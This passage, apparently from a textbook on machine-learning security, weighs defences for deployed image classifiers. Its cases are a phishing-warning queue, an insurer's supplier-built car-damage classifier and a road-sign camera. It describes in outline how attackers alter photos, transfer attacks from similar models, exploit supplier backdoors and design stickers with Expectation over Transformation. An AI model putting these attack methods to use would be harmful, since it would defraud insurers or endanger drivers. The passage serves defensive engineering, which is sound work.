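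As a fallback, the system shows a warning on queued pages until an analyst has checked them. Suppose an unnecessary warning costs $1 in annoyed customers, a stolen password costs $200, and half of visitors would fall for the page. The warning is then worth showing if the chance that the page is phishing exceeds 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%. The chance is probably well above that for the uncertain pages. If the queue grows too long, analysts can start with the pages that have the most visitors.

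### A classifier bought from a supplier

Suppose an insurer receives 2,000 photographs of damaged cars a day. It has bought a classifier that labels the damage "none", "minor" or "severe", and the contract gives no access to the parameters. A minor claim pays $500 and a severe one $3,000. A dishonest customer could faintly alter a photograph so that the classifier labels the damage as more severe than a person would.

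Buyers tend to leave this problem to the supplier. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) quotes one organisation that used machine learning as a service and said of its suppliers that it would "expect them to provide these robust algorithms and platforms". A buyer has little to rely on if the contract doesn't include that expectation. The German office adds that an outside supplier's model may contain a hidden backdoor, and that attackers may have the same model if it is public. Even if they don't, attacks developed on a model of similar design transfer better.

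Limiting queries helps only a little. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Nobody can file that many claims unnoticed, but an attacker with a similar model can use it to prepare the photograph without querying the target model.

DiffPure and denoised smoothing, the two obvious additions to a frozen classifier, are weak here. DiffPure's robust accuracy on ImageNet fell to 22% in the strongest test. Denoised smoothing provides a proof, but an l2 radius of 0.5 on a 224-by-224 image guarantees stability only up to 0.33/255 if the attacker changes every pixel by the same amount, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image file can store (1/255).

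Because the insurer controls what each label does, it can do better by letting the classifier settle minor claims and sending every "severe" claim to a clerk. A clerk who looks at a slightly altered photograph still sees a small dent, so the customer gains nothing from the attack. If a fifth of claims are severe and each takes three minutes to check, the clerks have 20 hours of work a day.

A customer with an undamaged car can still aim for "minor" and collect $500. Random audits can make this unprofitable. If getting caught costs the customer $5,000 in penalties and lost cover, the insurer must audit more than 500/(500 + 5,000), or 9.1%, of minor claims. Auditing a tenth of up to 1,600 claims adds eight hours of work a day, bringing the clerks' total to 28 hours, compared with 100 for checking every claim.

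The insurer therefore restricts and audits the predictions and leaves the classifier as it is. This amounts to detection in which the predicted label itself triggers a check. On a busy day, such as after a hailstorm, the fallback is to delay severe claims. The insurer could also run smoothing on the waiting photographs and have clerks start with those whose votes are stable, but it should not pay a claim on the basis of the certificate. None of this stops a customer from photographing someone else's wreck, so the usual checks for that kind of fraud are still needed. When the contract is due for renewal, the insurer can ask for a robust version of the classifier, with a written threat model and the results of an adaptive attack.

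### A road-sign camera and stickers

Suppose a carmaker's camera reads road signs, and someone might put a sticker on one. The sticker can have any pattern, but its size is limited, so a patch certificate can cover all the permitted changes. PatchCleanser, for example, certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against one square patch covering 2% of the image.

The carmaker has to convert that percentage into centimetres. If a sign 60 cm wide just fills the cropped image, 2% of the crop is 72 square centimetres, the area of a square sticker 8.5 cm wide. The certificate doesn't apply to a 10 cm sticker, which covers 2.8% of the crop, or to two small stickers far apart. The carmaker can plan for larger patches, but fewer signs will then qualify for a certificate.

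Reading the sign many times does not solve the problem. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 50 metres before a sign in 3.6 seconds, enough time for a camera taking 20 pictures a second to take 72. Averaging the readings reduces random errors, but the sticker is in every picture, and attackers can use Expectation over Transformation to design one that works from many angles and distances. Agreement among the 72 readings is therefore no evidence that they are right.

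Attacks may be very rare, so whether a defence is justified depends on how much harm an error under attack would do. Suppose one reading in a million is under attack, and certification lowers clean accuracy by one point but prevents errors on 62% of the attacked readings. The defence is then worthwhile only if an error under attack is about 16,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one. This may be true of a missed stop sign at a busy junction, since most ordinary errors are harmless if a map corrects them, but it is unlikely to be true of a parking sign.

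The carmaker chooses robust classification with patch certificates for the signs whose misreading could cause a crash, and ordinary training for the rest. It should also test the certified model in fog and rain, because bad weather is far more common than adversarial stickers.

The fallback has to work without the driver, since an inattentive driver may need several seconds to take over. If the camera's reading has no certificate or disagrees with the map, the car can follow the lower of the two speed limits and alert the driver. A sticker that makes the camera read a 30 sign as 80 then doesn't raise the limit the car follows if the map also has 30. If the map shows a stop sign that the camera doesn't detect, the car should stop.

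An attacker can still use this rule to slow traffic, for instance by making an 80 look like a 30. The car should therefore slow down gently and never brake hard because of a sign alone. It can also report the disagreement, so that someone checks the sign after several reports from the same place.
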